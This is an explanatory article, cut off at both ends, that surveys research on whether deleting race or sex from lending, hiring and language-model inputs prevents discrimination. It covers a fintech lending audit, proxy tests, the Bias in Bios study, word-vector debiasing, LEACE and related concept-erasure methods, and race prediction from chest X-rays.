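| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
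| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Black and Hispanic borrowers paid almost the same average interest rate, but Black borrowers defaulted more often. Women paid almost the same rate as men and defaulted less often.

Default rates alone don't show whether a lender has been lenient with one group, because they can differ even when the lender treats everyone alike. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's risk of default exactly and approves everyone whose risk is below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the second group will default about four times as often, although both faced the same cut-off. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality, because the averages include many people who are far from the margin of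 approval. Comparing the lender's returns on each group largely avoids the problem, since riskier borrowers pay more interest to make up for their defaults. Hispanic borrowers in the audit defaulted more often than white ones, but they also paid more interest, and the lender earned a similar return on both groups.

The profit test assumes that the lender cares only about average returns, but this platform deliberately aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. If Black borrowers and men had been safer than others, the low returns on their loans could have been intentional. However, the platform's target returns for both groups were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent them. Aiming for higher returns on riskier loans should, if anything, have made loans to these groups slightly more profitable.

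Another possible explanation is that men and Black borrowers shop around more and accept only good offers. The researchers checked this with a second dataset of 125,345 loan applications from 2021 to 2023. They estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and found the same pattern. This check is weaker than the main result because it uses the outcomes of actual borrowers to estimate outcomes for people who turned their offers down.

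A lender could also produce such gaps by charging more to people who are willing to pay more. Coots and colleagues think the test should catch this practice, because US courts have rejected "market forces" as a justification for unequal loan terms.

### What the blind model got wrong

The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same inputs, which excluded race and sex. This blind model clearly underestimated how often Black borrowers defaulted and slightly overestimated how often women did. It was well calibrated for men and for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The researchers also trained an aware model that added estimated probabilities of each borrower's race and sex, and it was well calibrated for every group.

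The interest rates the platform actually charged suggest that its own model made the same errors. A borrower with a higher predicted risk should pay a higher rate, so people who pay the same rate should default equally often. But at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. A regulator could repeat this check without seeing a lender's model, because it requires only interest rates, repayment records and an estimate of each borrower's group.

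A lender that compared the two models only on overall accuracy would have missed the problem and seen no reason to prefer the aware model. The AUC for telling defaulters from repayers was 0.665 for the blind model and 0.667 for the aware one, a difference well within the margin of error.

The averaging formula for blind models explains how one model can err in opposite directions. With two groups, a and b, and Y equal to 1 for a default, it can be rearranged to give the blind model's error for members of group b:

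E(Y | X) − E(Y | X, b) = P(a | X) × [E(Y | X, a) − E(Y | X, b)]

The left-hand side is the blind prediction minus the default rate of group b's members with inputs X. The expression in square brackets is group a's default rate minus group b's at the same inputs. If b defaults more often than a, this difference is negative and the blind prediction is too low for b, while if b defaults less often, the prediction is too high. The audit's results fit a population in which, among borrowers with the same inputs, Black borrowers default more often than others and women default less often than men.

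The other term, P(a | X), affects the size of the error. Suppose that among people with the same inputs, 10% of group a and 14% of group b default, and b makes up 20% of them. The blind prediction is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 14% = 10.8%, which is 3.2 points too low for b and 0.8 points too high for a. The smaller group has the larger error, which may be why the model looked well calibrated for white borrowers, who had nearly half the loans, but not for Black borrowers.

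The error disappears when the inputs fully reveal the group, so this kind of miscalibration comes from weak proxies. But in the two-district example, a strong proxy caused the harm because the records wrongly showed that one group repaid less. The defaults in the audit were real, so hiding race and sex removed accurate information about risk.

Nobody knows why borrowers with the same inputs defaulted at different rates. Coots and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that some people have more relatives and friends who can help when money is short, which a credit file doesn't show. Other research they cite has found errors in the same directions, with consumer credit scores underestimating risk for Black borrowers and scores used in subprime lending overestimating it for women.

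### What an aware model would change

Coots and colleagues estimate that switching to the aware model would cut approval rates by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men. Approval rates would rise by about 1 point for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants and by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and would hardly change for the other groups.

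The authors offer these figures only as an illustration, because they consider an aware lending model unlawful in the United States, as a form of disparate treatment. They add that the blind model's pricing gaps could themselves amount to disparate impact, at least under the law before a 2026 US credit rule.

Whether the aware model would be fairer is also debatable. The audit counts a price difference between groups as discriminatory if creditworthiness doesn't explain it, so underpriced loans for Black borrowers count just as much as overpriced ones for women. But some people will think that a history of discrimination helped make Black borrowers riskier, and they may not want a lender to charge for that risk more accurately. The audit can't settle who ought to bear the cost of that risk.

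The evidence is limited to one lender and one kind of loan, and the borrowers repaid those loans partly during the pandemic. The test covers only pricing, so a lender that turned away Black applicants at random and then priced the remaining loans fairly would pass it. Estimating race adds error, and research the authors cite suggests that such estimates can make racial gaps look smaller than they are. Because BISG uses addresses, some of what looks like an effect of race may be an effect of neighbourhood. The calibration results come mainly from a reconstruction. The check against real interest rates makes the reconstruction more credible, but the authors claim only that miscalibration explains at least part of the difference in profits.

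### Recovering a trait from a mortgage application

The platform's inputs evidently didn't fully reveal race and sex. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) used mortgage records to test how much ordinary loan inputs reveal about such traits. The data come from a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston survey of about 3,000 mortgage applications from around 1990. They are old, but they include more than 40 details about each application, as well as the applicant's race, sex, age and marital status.

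The survey didn't record whether borrowers repaid, so Gillis simulated defaults using the banks' decisions to approve or reject applications, adjusted to match a realistic default rate. The resulting predictions of risk therefore show how an algorithm might behave, but not how often any group really defaults. The tests of how well inputs reveal a trait don't have this weakness, because they use real inputs and traits.

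A model used the other inputs to guess whether an applicant was older or younger than the local median, with an AUC of 0.84. The AUC for marital status was 0.90. Lenders with newer kinds of data, such as shopping and payment histories, could probably guess these traits more accurately.

Because of redlining, postcodes are the standard example of a proxy for race, and cautious lenders leave them out. Gillis reports a result that casts doubt on this approach: ordinary loan inputs predicted whether a borrower was Black more accurately than postcodes did, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.79 respectively. Gillis's text lists the higher figure for postcodes, but this contradicts the article's conclusion and graph, so the two figures appear to have been swapped.

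Removing the ten inputs most closely correlated with race narrowed the gap between white and minority applicants' median predicted risk but didn't close it. Some of the narrowing happened only because a model with fewer inputs makes more similar predictions for everyone.

More data can make deleting a trait either less important or less effective, depending on why the trait predicts default. If race is useful only because it correlates with wealth, a lender that measures wealth properly gains nothing from also knowing race. But if a trait such as age affects future income directly, richer data will mostly help the model reconstruct it. Gillis expects that, in such cases, models with and without access to the trait could eventually become indistinguishable.

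Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that controlling an algorithm's inputs will stop it from discriminating. Gillis proposes that regulators test the results instead. Before a lender used a new pricing rule, a regulator would apply it to a set of hypothetical borrowers and check whether similar borrowers paid similar prices, and whether the new rule widened the price gaps between groups compared with the old one.

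This seems more informative than reading a list of inputs, but somebody still has to decide which borrowers count as similar. Coots and colleagues count borrowers as similar if they have the same risk, and argue that they should pay the same price. Their test needs repayment records, so a regulator could apply it only after the loans had been made.

### When deletion widens a gap

Gillis imagines a blind lender that uses college attendance as a sign of ability, in a world where colleges discriminate against minority applicants. Attendance can then understate minority applicants' ability, just as the exam understated one group's ability.

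In an invented example, groups A and B are the same size, and half of each has high ability. In both groups, 4% of high-ability people and 12% of the others default, so each group has a default rate of 8%. In group A, 80% of high-ability people and 20% of the others went to college. Discrimination halves these figures in group B, to 40% and 10%.

People who went to college default at a rate of 5.6% in both groups. Among those who didn't, the rate is 10.4% in A but only 8.8% in B, because B's include more able people whom the colleges turned away. A blind model can't tell the groups apart, so it predicts the combined rate of 9.4% for everyone who didn't go to college. That is half of A and three-quarters of B, so the model predicts an average default rate of about 7.5% for A and 8.5% for B, although the groups default equally often. An aware model would predict an average of 8% for both.

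*Ignorance isn't bliss*, an article by Reid and O'Callaghan for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, demonstrates the same effect with simulated hiring data. About a third of the applicants are women, and suitable women tend to have less work experience than suitable men. A model that used experience and gender chose a group that was 27% female. When it was retrained without gender, the share fell to 17% and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%. The first model had given men a small penalty to offset their greater experience. The second could not make this adjustment, so it picked many unsuitable men over suitable women.

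The formula for the blind model's error covers both examples. Deleting a trait tends to hurt a group whose members have better recorded outcomes than other people with the same inputs, and to help a group whose members have worse ones. On the fintech platform, women had better outcomes than others with the same inputs, and Black borrowers had worse ones. Deletion therefore harmed women, a group that the law protects, by overpricing their loans. A developer usually can't know in advance whether deleting a trait will help or hurt a group, and Gillis likewise warns that including a trait doesn't always reduce disparities.

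### How lenders screen their inputs

Lenders generally go further than deleting race and sex. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes removing protected traits and their proxies as perhaps the most lenient way to apply US credit law. Emily Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) and found that lenders do more to prevent discrimination than companies in most other fields, mainly because government examiners check on them. Their methods vary widely, however. Many lenders sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists using judgement and improvised statistics, and regulators have given them no precise standard for deciding when an input is a proxy.

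Sharma (2026) proposes such a standard in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an online lending marketplace. The company funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods, so it has a commercial interest in their success.

The test divides an input's values into ranges, such as ten equal-sized bands of income, and estimates what share of the people in each range belong to a protected group. It flags the input as a proxy if the share in any range reaches a threshold, T:

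T = B × p / (1 − p + B × p)

Here p is the group's share of the population, and B is the strength of evidence the lender requires, expressed as a ratio. When B is 19, members of the group must be 19 times as likely as other people to fall in that range. If the group makes up 50% of the population, T is then 9.5 / (0.5 + 9.5), or 95%. If it makes up 3%, T is 0.57 / (0.97 + 0.57), or 37%.

The threshold has to vary because a fixed one would be much harder for small groups to reach, and so would protect the smallest minorities least. To make up 95% of a range, a group with a 3% share of the population would have to be about 614 times as likely as others to fall in it. A group with an 80% share would have to be only 4.75 times as likely.

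The test looks for the range of an input that reveals the most about group membership, because averages can hide it. In one of Sharma's simulations, a group made up 20% of the population but 91% of the people in one range of an input. The input's AUC for guessing group membership was only 0.52, barely better than chance, because most of its values didn't help identify the group. Similarly, in the Adult census data, a common average measure rates being born in the United States as more informative about whether someone is Asian or a Pacific Islander than being born in China, India or Vietnam. Sharma's test flagged China, India and Vietnam.

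The formula doesn't determine what value of B a lender should use. Lenders and regulators accept credit scores as an input, even though the scores differ considerably between racial groups. Sharma suggests calculating B for such accepted inputs and using the results as a guide. That would make decisions more consistent, but also build existing judgements about acceptable inputs into the standard.

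Testing one input at a time also misses combinations. Suppose a group makes up 3% of the population, and its members are five times as likely as other people to fall in a certain range of each of three inputs. Only 13% of the people in any one of these ranges belong to the group, far below the 37% threshold, so all three inputs pass. If the inputs are unrelated among members and among non-members, the ratios multiply to 125, and 79% of the people who fall in all three ranges belong to the group. Sharma acknowledges this limit and recommends that lenders also test their models' decisions for disparate impact.

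Estimating race causes a further difficulty, because an imperfect estimate usually makes a revealing range look less revealing than it is. If the method gives every member of a group a 90% chance of belonging and everyone else a 10% chance, a range that is 95% members will appear to be only 86%. A lender that knows how accurate the estimates are can lower the threshold to allow for this. The correction fails for postcodes when lenders estimate race with BISG, their usual method, because BISG already uses the address. The test is then unreliable for postcodes, the best-known proxy.

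### Deleting a flagged input or adjusting it

Deleting a flagged input can make the model less accurate. Sharma measured this with 2018 census data from California, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Removing education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Education was flagged because people whom the census lists as "some other race" made up about 12% of the sample but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma, which was just enough to reach the threshold when B was 3. With B at 19, the threshold would have been 72% and education would not have been flagged.

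A lender that removed every input correlated with race would lose much more accuracy than one that deleted a single input. Gillis points out that most inputs to credit decisions, even traditional ones, correlate with some protected trait. In the mortgage simulation, a model restricted to a few conventional inputs predicted default less accurately and gave borrowers more similar scores.

Restricting a lender's inputs can make its predictions less accurate, which can hurt the people the restriction is supposed to protect. In 2010, about 11% of US adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had one that a standard model couldn't score. A lender allowed to use only conventional inputs has little reason to approve them. Traditional credit scores may also leave out on-time rent payments, which matters more for minorities because they are more likely to rent. Gillis cites a federal regulator's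 report that one lender's algorithm approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. But newer data can contain new proxies, so it is hard to predict whether using it will narrow or widen the gaps between groups.

Sharma proposes adjusting a flagged input instead of deleting it. For instance, the length of a person's credit history helps predict repayment but can also reveal that the person is old. A lender could cap the recorded length at a certain number of years, so that the longest histories no longer stand out but shorter ones still help predict repayment.

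The full method automates this idea. A separate model, the adjuster, calculates a correction for each person from their other inputs and adds it to the flagged input. The adjuster is trained to reduce the group's largest share in any range while keeping the corrections small. Only training requires data on the protected trait. In one version of the census experiment, the group's largest share in any range of education fell from 29% to 16%, and the adjusted input kept 77% of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost. Adding enough random noise to lower the share to 20% eliminated the whole accuracy benefit.

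This adjustment may do little to protect borrowers, though. The adjuster calculates the correction entirely from inputs that the lending model also receives. A sufficiently flexible lending model could learn the same calculation, subtract the correction and recover the original value. The adjusted data as a whole would then reveal as much about race as before, and an ideal model would make the same predictions. Real models won't recover the original value perfectly, but a lender would have to compare their decisions with and without the adjustment to know whether it changed anything for borrowers. Sharma doesn't claim that an adjusted input satisfies anti-discrimination law.

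## Hiring software and biographies with gender removed

A lender can list and question each of its model's inputs, but hiring software often reads free text, in which any of thousands of words may hint at an applicant's sex. The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Dastin (2018) described it in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous people who knew the project.

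### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014, Amazon's team began work on a tool that rated job candidates from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. Amazon had received the résumés used for training over ten years, mostly from men.

By 2015 the company had realised that the tool wasn't rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing code, but favoured verbs more common in male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

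Engineers edited the models to make them neutral towards the penalised terms, but Dastin's sources said the models could still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. Anyone checking a list of penalised terms would notice "women's", but the verb "executed" looks like an ordinary description of work, and a model can combine hundreds of such words even if each is only weakly linked to sex. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The tool had also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random.

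Little else about the tool is public. Dastin doesn't compare men's and women's ratings, before or after the engineers' changes, or say what the models learned to predict. If they learned to predict whom Amazon had hired, they may have copied recruiters' preferences. If they looked for résumés that resembled earlier ones, the shortage of women among past applicants could have been enough to cause the bias. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence that a model can find proxies for sex in a résumé, but we can't tell from it how much removing them helps.

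### Predicting occupations from biographies

*Bias in Bios* (2019), a public experiment, offers better evidence on that question. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 short biographies from an archive of web pages. Each opened by stating the person's occupation, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers removed that sentence and trained models to predict from the remaining text which of 28 occupations the person had. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.

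Recruiters do something similar when they search the web for candidates. If their software doesn't recognise a surgeon as a surgeon, that person may never hear about a surgeon's job.

The researchers tried three kinds of model. The simplest recorded which words appeared in a biography. The second averaged numerical representations of the words, and the third was a neural network that processed the words in order. The researchers trained each model once on the full text and once after deleting first names, pronouns such as "she" and "his", and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms.

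With the full text, the simplest model recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones, a true-positive gap of 16.5 points. As a result, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the model recognised. Across occupations, the smaller an occupation's share of women, the worse the models did at recognising its women compared with its men. The correlation between the gap and the share of women was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the model, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

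Deleting names and pronouns reduced the gaps and hardly affected overall accuracy, so it was worth doing. But the gaps remained very large in some occupations, and their correlation with the share of women in each occupation fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

The edited biographies still revealed gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues took equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation gave no clue. A classifier using the list of words in each biography guessed gender correctly 65.5% of the time, and a neural network did so 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother", but the researchers found that so many words correlated with gender that deleting them all wouldn't be feasible. They compare the problem to orchestra auditions, where players perform behind a curtain but the sound of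 their shoes can still reveal their sex.

### Why accurate labels still produce a gap

The labels in this experiment are the occupations the biographies state, so label bias is an unlikely cause of the gap. A more likely cause is that men and women really are distributed differently across occupations.

Suppose a set of biographies fit surgeons and physicians equally well, and half belong to each occupation. Women make up 15% of these surgeons and 50% of these physicians. A model given each person's gender assigns a man a 63% chance of being a surgeon (0.85 / (0.85 + 0.5)) and a woman a 23% chance (0.15 / (0.15 + 0.5)). If it picks the more likely occupation, it classifies every male surgeon correctly and every female surgeon as a physician.

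Now suppose a developer deletes gender but leaves in a word that 30% of the women and 10% of the men use, whatever their occupation. The word appears in 13% of the surgeons' biographies and 20% of the physicians'. Someone who uses it has a 39% chance of being a surgeon, and someone who doesn't has a 52% chance. The model therefore identifies only the surgeons who don't use the word, which is 90% of the male surgeons and 70% of the female surgeons. Deleting gender has cut the gap from 100 percentage points to 20, and the remaining gap exists because the word is a proxy for gender.

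The word is unrelated to the work itself. It makes the model slightly more accurate overall, but only because it is correlated with gender. The model is also three times as likely to miss a female surgeon as a male one, because women use the word three times as often.

Such errors could also accumulate. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which only the people a classifier recognised became the next round's candidates, and the underrepresented gender's share kept shrinking. Nobody else could join the pool, so the simulation is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Employers that learn only from the people they hire face a related problem.

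### Removing a direction from word vectors

Deleting gendered words leaves many other clues to gender in a text, so researchers have also tried to remove gender from word vectors, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words. Software learns these vectors from large amounts of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vectors can also pick up stereotypes. In one well-known example, a set trained on news articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

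In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a remedy. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a gender direction, and in practice they combined ten such pairs. If g is that direction, scaled to a length of 1, the edited version of a word vector w is

w′ = w − (w · g) g

The product w · g measures how far the word lies along the gender direction, so the formula removes exactly that part of the vector. Afterwards, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he".

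Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the gender information survives this edit. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most strongly towards "she", leaving out explicitly gendered words such as "mother". A clustering algorithm that was given no gender labels sorted the edited vectors into two groups, which matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on the edited vectors of 1,000 words predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

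The edit changed how close each word was to "he" and "she" but left the distances between other words mostly the same. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could learn from stereotypical words like these to favour men, even without access to gender. Their experiment tests word vectors, though, not decisions about people.

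### Training against an adversary

Another approach removes the protected trait while the model is learning. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a classifier uses it to do the main task. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the trait from the same representation. Training improves the adversary's guesses while adjusting the encoder to make them worse. Writing λ for the weight the developer gives to hiding the trait, the encoder minimises

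main-task error − λ × adversary's error

If the adversary does no better than chance, the trait seems to be gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. The main task was to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The traits were the tweeter's race (estimated from language and location), gender and age. Each trait had two equally common values, so random guessing would be right half the time.

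The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design to predict the trait from the same data.

| Main task and trait | New classifier's accuracy, ordinary training | New classifier's accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
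| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training had hidden some of the information, but much less than the adversary's score suggested. The encoder had learned to hide the trait from one particular adversary, and a new one could still find it. Using five adversaries at once lowered the recovery of race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but made training less stable. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that developers should never trust the adversary's own score and should always check the result with a separately trained classifier.

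### Exact erasure for linear classifiers

Later methods edited finished representations instead of training an encoder against an adversary. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier, which predicts the trait from a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. They removed the direction that the classifier relied on, then repeated the process with a new classifier. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries, still reached 85.0%.

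*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that so many rounds were unnecessary. A single projection based on the two groups' averages protected against linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the rest of the information less. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) then proved that a linear classifier can learn nothing about a trait if and only if every group has the same average representation.

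Here, "learn nothing" means that no linear score can achieve a lower loss than one constant score for everybody. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions that training reduces. The theorem covers convex losses, which include the standard ones for linear classifiers. With a convex loss, replacing everyone's score with the average score of their group never increases the average loss. If the groups have the same average representation, any linear score also has the same average in each group, so this replacement gives everyone the same score without increasing the loss.

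Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the mean squared distance that they move. When there are two groups, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Here x is a person's representation, μ is the average over everyone, d is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which gives how much each number in the representation varies and how the numbers vary together. The fraction is a single number for each person, so the formula moves everyone's representation along the direction of d, by different amounts. Calculating d requires data on the trait, but the finished formula can be applied to a new person without it.

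Suppose a model represents each of four people by two numbers.

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | (4, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Second woman | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| First man | (2, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Second man | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The women's average is (3, 2) and the men's is (1, 2), so d is (2, 0). The first number has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. With these values, the formula takes each person's first number minus their second and subtracts the result from the first number. That result is 1 for both women and −1 for both men, so the women's first numbers fall by 1, the men's rise by 1, and both averages become (2, 2).

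A cruder edit would set everyone's first number to the overall average of 2. This would also make the averages equal, but would move two people two steps and leave the other two in place. The mean squared distance would be 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

In that example, the edit made each woman's representation identical to a man's, so no classifier could tell the women from the men. Such exact matches are rare in real data. Suppose instead that four women have the representations (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), and four men have (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. Logistic regression, a standard linear method, would give each person a 50% chance of being a woman.

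But the women's numbers are more spread out. The sum of their squares is 9 for every woman and 1 for every man, so a classifier that can learn this rule identifies everyone correctly. The theorem rules out an improvement in convex loss, but it doesn't rule out every straight cut-off. For example, a hand-picked rule that labels people as women when their first number is above 2 is right for five of the eight people.

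Belrose and colleagues suspected that no practical method could hide a trait from every non-linear classifier without damaging other information, unless the developer knew in detail how the data arose. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, still called the problem largely open. They look for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, including their spread. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer hides the trait better but loses more of the other information.

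In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) measured how much information about gender earlier methods had left in the biographies. They represented the biographies using BERT, an early language model and a forerunner of those that now screen job applicants. After the best earlier method, a non-linear classifier still predicted gender 8 points better than chance, or 14 points better if BERT had first been tuned to predict occupations. Their own method, Obliviator, reduced gender prediction to about chance in small steps, but made occupations harder to predict.

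The loss of accuracy depended on the language model. Obliviator removed gender with only a mild loss when it used representations from DeepSeek, a more capable model, and occupation labels to guide the erasure. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss comes partly from how a model mixes gender with occupation, and not only from how the two are linked in the world. In a separate test on tweets, accuracy fell further when the data used for erasure had a more skewed mix of groups.

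*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) removes gender with even less loss of other information. Its method trains an encoder to produce a representation that is independent of gender, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that representation plus the person's gender. If the decoder succeeds, the new representation must have kept everything except gender. On BERT, the method kept about 74% accuracy at predicting occupations while reducing accuracy at predicting gender to about 56%, close to chance. Obliviator kept 61% accuracy on occupations with occupation labels and 56% without them. *MANCE* (2026) limits the damage by keeping edited representations close to naturally occurring ones, and developers can combine it with earlier erasure methods.

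Simai and colleagues prove that their method gives full protection if the representation is independent of gender and the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly, but they don't prove that training ever meets these conditions. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender, which isn't true of occupations.

That assumption matters because complete erasure makes some errors unavoidable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women and 60 of 1,000 men are surgeons. A classifier that uses only a representation independent of gender must label the same share of women and men as surgeons. If it labels 10 in each group, it misses at least 50 male surgeons. If it labels 60, it wrongly includes at least 50 women. Any number in between also produces at least 50 errors. Hardt and colleagues found the same problem with demographic parity. Simai and colleagues themselves say that erasure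 is "not a fairness guarantee".

### Gender within a profession

A trait can be hidden in a dataset as a whole but visible in part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues noted that a classifier might be unable to predict gender across all the biographies but still predict it among nurses, so they trained each of their classifiers on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. Belrose and colleagues erased gender across all professions at once.

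Both teams tested their methods on BERT representations of the biographies, with names and pronouns left in. The gap in the table is the square root of the average squared true-positive gap across all 28 occupations, so gaps that favour men and gaps that favour women don't cancel out.

| Study | Representation | Accuracy at predicting occupation | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Original | 80.9% | 0.184 |
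| Ravfogel and colleagues | After repeated projection | 75.2% | 0.095 |
| Belrose and colleagues | Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Belrose and colleagues | After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Belrose and colleagues | After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

LEACE seemed to more than halve the gap while lowering accuracy by two points. But when the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the edited representations, most of the gap came back. The refitted classifier was linear, and it still treated men and women differently, even though no linear classifier could detect gender in the data as a whole.

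He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. Suppose again that 1% of women and 6% of men are surgeons, and that a linear score for being a surgeon averages m₁ among surgeons and m₀ among everyone else. If the score hides gender within both categories, these averages are the same for men and women. The average for all men then exceeds the average for all women by

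(6% − 1%) × (m₁ − m₀)

Hiding gender in the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero, so m₁ must equal m₀. But then the score does not help identify surgeons. A developer who erases gender overall must therefore either lose the linear information about who is a surgeon or leave gender readable among surgeons, among non-surgeons, or in both groups.

He and colleagues found the same problem in photographs of celebrities. In all four image models they tested, traits remained detectable after LEACE among people with the same value of the main label. They propose a version of LEACE that equalises the groups' averages separately within each value of that label.

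That version seems better suited to hiring if the aim is to reduce the true-positive gap, which compares female surgeons with male surgeons regardless of how many of each there are. It may also explain why Ravfogel and colleagues got a low gap by working within professions, although their general procedure includes refitting the classifier. Their low gap came with a loss of almost six points of accuracy. Neither team tested its method on real hiring decisions.

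### Whether a model uses what it contains

A valid objection to many of these experiments is that a trait can be recoverable from a representation without affecting any decision. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their tweets so that race didn't help predict sentiment, yet a new classifier could still recover race from the encoder's output. Recovery shows only that a model could use the trait. If the representation contained no trace of the trait, a decision based on it couldn't depend on the trait. But a linear classifier can't establish that the trait is absent, because a neural network might find it where the linear classifier fails.

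Showing that a model uses gender information requires changing that information and checking whether the model's decisions change. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this by removing first names from the full biographies and swapping the other gendered words, such as "he" and "she". The predicted occupation changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of people, depending on the model, which is direct evidence that the models used explicit signs of gender. They recognised some female surgeons as surgeons only when the biographies used male pronouns.

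The evidence is weaker for the models trained without names and pronouns. The neural network put more weight on the word "women" when names and pronouns were removed, which suggests that it used the word as a proxy for gender. It did this even for occupations with little or no true-positive gap, so using gender doesn't always produce a gap. A gap also doesn't prove that a model uses gender, because male and female surgeons, for instance, may specialise in different fields, and a model may recognise one field more easily.

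Erasing a trait can test whether a model uses it, provided the edit removes little else. Belrose and colleagues showed this with parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in BERT. Earlier research had found that linear classifiers could identify parts of speech most easily from BERT's early layers. Yet erasing them with LEACE damaged the model's predictions most in layer 11, near the end. Erasing them by repeated projection did the most damage in layer 6, but that method removed 360 dimensions where LEACE removed 17, so some of the damage probably came from losing unrelated information.

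By this test, the occupation classifier did use gender, because LEACE cut its true-positive gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and barely reduced its accuracy. The gap rose to 0.158 after refitting, which shows that recoverable information matters even if a model does not currently use it, because the model may start using it after retraining. An employer that updates its hiring model therefore has to measure the gap again after each update, which requires knowing the applicants' gender.

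## Medical scans from which software can infer race

A chest X-ray has no word or column for race that a developer could delete, the way they could delete "she" from a biography. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from such an image. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary image-recognition networks can predict it very accurately.

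### Predicting race from an image

The researchers trained neural networks to predict whether patients had reported their race as Asian, Black or white. They used about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private one from Emory University in Atlanta. The AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99 on new patients from the collection a network was trained on, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on patients from a different collection. Networks could also distinguish Black from white patients using chest CT scans, with an AUC of 0.96, or 0.87 to 0.90 on scans from other hospitals. The AUC was 0.92 for X-rays of the neck and 0.81 for mammograms.

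Racial groups differ on average in body size, bone density and how often they have certain diseases. The researchers tested whether such differences explained the result by trying to predict race from these factors without an image.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases | 0.57 to 0.61 |
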